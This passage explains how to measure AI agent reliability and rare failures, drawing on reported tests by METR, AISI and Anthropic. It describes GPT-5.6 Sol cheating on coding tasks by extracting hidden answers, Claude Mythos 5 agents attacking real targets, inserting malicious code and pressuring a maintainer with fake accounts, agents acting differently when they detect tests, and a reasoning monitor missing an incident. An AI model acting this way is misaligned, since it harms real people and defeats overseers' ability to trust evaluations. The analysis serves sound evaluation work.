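Shared failures have already happened in tests. In September 2026, Anthropic analysed four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. In one incident, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 all attacked the same company because it had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. The sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the model, was connected to the internet by mistake.

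### Twelve measures of reliability

A success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that makes a formatting error from one that deletes a database. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore propose twelve measures across four dimensions, which they base on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

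| Dimension | Measure | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Repeated runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Repeated runs take the same steps in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls vary little between runs |
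| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools time out or return errors |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy holds up when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | The agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
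| Predictability | Brier score | Squared gaps between confidence and outcome are small |
| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks involve a breach of the rules |
| Safety | Harm severity | The breaches that do occur are minor |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and ran each task five times. They left out 24 other τ-bench tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

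Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Most models handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Calibration improved in recent models, and the newest ones broke fewer rules. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

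Five runs per task are enough to reveal ordinary inconsistency, but they would usually miss method A's slow run. The resource score is e^(−CV), where CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The true CV of method A's running time is about 29, so its score should be practically zero. But in 99.5% of five-run tests, every run takes a minute and the method gets the maximum score of 1.

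For safety, Rabanser and colleagues measure how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how bad the breach is. They then combine the two:

safety = 1 − (probability of a breach) × (average severity of a breach).

Another language model judges each task and rates any breach as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The researchers leave this score out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could otherwise make up for it with good scores elsewhere. They treat safety as a constraint, so other gains can't offset any deterioration in it.

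The separation is useful, but the severity weights are too close together for the choice between agents A and B. Suppose agent A commits one high-severity breach in 50,000 tasks, and a third agent commits one low-severity breach in 100 tasks. Their safety scores are 0.99998 and 0.9975, so agent A appears safer. But if a high-severity breach costs $100,000 and a low-severity one costs $1, agent A's breaches cost an average of $2 per task and the third agent's cost 1 cent. The scale treats a high-severity breach as four times as bad as a low-severity one, but in this example it is 100,000 times as bad.

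The tests were also too small to detect breaches that rare. Running the 26 customer-service tasks five times each gives 130 runs, and even if none of them contained a serious breach, the rate could still be as high as 2.3%. If breaches depend entirely on the task, there are only 26 independent observations, and the rate could be as high as about 11%. Rabanser and colleagues found that serious breaches were rare and wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of breach.

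### Cheating runs in METR's test

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time, and calls this the model's 50% time horizon.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three very different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

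| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that under METR's usual scoring rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counted as success, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, so the scoring rule affects the ranking as well as the size of the gap.

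METR's usual rule of counting a run that copies the answer as a failure is right for someone who wants working software. It may underestimate what the model can do, since a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate. The discarded runs aren't a random sample, so the problem is similar to averaging the cost of completed runs only.

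Cheating was common in this test, so a larger sample would not have settled the matter. METR instead concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. The cheating rate is also worth reporting separately, because a user may care more about an agent that breaks rules than about one that fails while following them. METR warns that this rate can depend on the wording of the test's instructions.

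### Unsanctioned actions in AISI's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks. In July 2026, some of the agents went beyond the simulation and targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, lists 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

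Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8.2%. The 95% Wilson interval, which is adequate for a share this large, is 4.5% to 14.4%, and the exact interval is only slightly wider. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would give 15.6%, which overstates the probability that a run goes wrong because one run can include several actions. For example, an agent trying to get its code accepted may open two fake accounts and then contact the maintainer. AISI says that most of the 19 actions came from one such sustained effort by a single agent.

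Before comparing models, we need to know how many runs each had. The table uses exact intervals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions | Share of runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | at most 6.6% |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the figure of nine runs out of 43. If all runs were independent and both models were equally prone to such actions, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would occur about 2% of the time. That looks like good evidence that the two models differ.

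However, the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. If, for illustration, three of the nine Mythos 5 runs went wrong only because of these leftovers, counting those three as clean would raise the probability from 2% to 12%. Conditions may also have differed between the models. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits, and AISI's summary doesn't give the number of such runs for each model. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) makes the same point, calling the raw totals of 17 against 2 "a count, not a rate".

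Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports a later experiment in which Anthropic replayed the exercise with each model from the same point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. This is much stronger evidence that the models differ, but the 83% is the chance of an attack once a run has reached that point. As in splitting, it has to be multiplied by the chance of reaching that point to give the overall attack rate. The other models also had to continue from steps that Mythos 5 had taken, which they might never have taken themselves.

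None of these rates applies directly to ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

Anthropic's four incidents show how much a failure rate depends on which runs are counted. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought the model might have had internet access. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 run in 23,500. It later found a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed, which brought the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe, which puts the rate at about 1 in 69 million. This rate is about 3,000 times lower mainly because most of the added runs, many of them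 tests unrelated to hacking, offered little or no opportunity for this kind of failure.

### When the size of the loss is a guess

The company choosing between agents A and B treated the loss as a known $100,000, but the loss is usually less certain. AISI's incident caused no harm that anyone has found. If the maintainer had accepted the code, though, it could have reached everyone who installed the software, and any figure for that damage would be a guess.

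Critics of expected loss can argue that the result is arbitrary because it depends on a guess about the cost of a failure. Suppose that agent A fails once in 100,000 tasks. If a failure costs $50,000, agent A's expected loss is 50 cents per task and it is the better choice. If a failure costs $500,000, the expected loss is $5 per task and agent B is better. Both guesses may be defensible, so someone who prefers one agent can choose the guess that favors it.

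The problem remains even if the company considers a range of possible losses. Suppose it expects 90% of failures to cost $10,000, 9% to cost $100,000 and 1% to cost $10 million. The average is $118,000, and the $10 million failures account for $100,000 of it. If they made up 3% of failures instead, with the share of $10,000 failures reduced to match, the average would be about $318,000. At 0.1%, it would be about $28,000. The company hopes to avoid even one failure, but it would need to observe hundreds to tell these cases apart.

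Defenders of expected loss can reply that leaving the loss out is the same as assuming it is zero. A company that looks only at the $2 saving will choose agent A however bad the failure might be. Anyone who chooses agent A to save money is implicitly assuming that the failure rate multiplied by the loss is less than $2.

This reply is right about someone who ignores the failure. It is less convincing against someone who won't put a price on the failure but forbids the agent to delete records, because that person isn't treating the loss as zero. The critics are right that a single figure for the expected loss can look far more precise than it is, but the company can decide without a precise figure.

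The company can calculate the loss per failure at which the choice changes. At 1 failure in 100,000, that is $200,000. Judging whether the average failure would cost more or less than this is easier than estimating the loss itself. The company can also repeat the calculation with a low and a high estimate. If agent B is the better choice with both, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision.

Another approach is to set a maximum failure rate in advance, as aviation does. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a closed trial to real work, with stricter requirements for agents that act without human review. Setting a maximum rate avoids arguments about the price of a disaster, but the rate still implies a price. A company that accepts 1 failure in 50,000 tasks to save $2 a task is treating the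 failure as costing no more than $100,000.

It is often better to limit the damage the agent can do. Suppose the company keeps backups and restricts agent A's access so that no failure can cost more than $1,000. This puts a known limit on the loss, as a cap on running time does. The break-even probability rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500, so the 2,000 clean runs the company already has are enough evidence to choose agent A.

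Restrictions have costs and can fail. If they add $1 to each task, agent A saves only $1, so the break-even probability is 1 in 1,000 and the company needs about 3,000 clean runs. If they are free but 1 failure in 100 gets past them and costs the full $100,000, the average loss per failure is $1,990 and the company again needs about 3,000 clean runs. After its incident, AISI advised other testers to limit in advance what an agent can do, instead of relying on the agent to stay within its limits.

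### When behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in use

Suppose that 1% of the company's real tasks involve something absent from the benchmark, such as two customers with the same name, and that agent A causes its $100,000 loss in 1 in 100 of these tasks. Agent A's overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000, five times the break-even rate, and 150,000 clean benchmark runs would not reveal it.

Anthropic missed a weakness in this way in its checks before release. The company says it had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no permitted solution. It has since added such an exercise, but it expects that other gaps remain and says that building tests representative of real use is an open research problem.

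An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If agent A recognised 90% of the test runs and was careful in those, only 15,000 of the 150,000 clean runs would count as evidence about real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate there would be 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 50,000. If it recognised all of them, the test would provide no evidence about how often it fails when it believes the task is real.

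XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being tested. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

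Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise against dismissing a failure because the agent thought that nothing was real. In their simulations, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with models from other companies. An agent that talks itself into believing a situation is simulated could do the same in real use, so such failures should count, even though the exact rate may differ there.

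Tests can also exaggerate a risk. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its generally available models would have blocked three of its four incidents (it didn't analyse the fourth in the same depth). Testers also sometimes design a scenario to provoke bad behaviour. In 2025, critics complained that such tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that researchers replied that the tests show what a model can do in particular circumstances but don't prove that it will do so in use. That defence is reasonable, but it means that the tests' failure rates can't be used in a break-even calculation.

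A run counts as clean if nobody notices a failure, so missed failures make a system look safer than it is. If checkers catch a proportion d of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n apparently clean runs is about 3/(dn). Catching only half of failures therefore doubles the number of runs needed to reach the same bound. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was being done. GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, and METR warns that if its successors appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

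The most direct way to narrow the gap is to try the agent on the company's real tasks, with a person approving each action before it takes effect. A failure then does no damage if the reviewer spots it. The company should repeat the trial when the developer updates the agent.

### Checking a claim that one system is better

These questions are for a reader who sees a claim that one agent is cheaper, faster or safer than another.

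1. Does the score reflect rare, very bad runs, or only typical ones?
2. What is the worst thing the agent could plausibly do with the access it will have, and who would pay for it?
3. What is the break-even probability? Divide the saving per task by the extra cost of a failure.
4. How many runs were there, and on how many different tasks? If no failure occurred, compare 3/n with the break-even probability, using the number of tasks for n if failures may depend on the task.
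5. How did the testers count runs that they stopped, that failed or that broke the rules? Look for the result under each reasonable rule.
6. Are the reported failures separate runs or several events in the same run, and how many runs did each agent have?
7. Did both agents have the same instructions, time limits and safeguards, and will they have them in use?
8. Would the testers have noticed a failure if it had happened?
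9. Could one cause make every copy fail on the same day?
10. Does the better agent stay better if the loss is ten times larger or ten times smaller?
11. Who could have stopped the result from being published? METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and added that it had not changed its conclusions because of their review.
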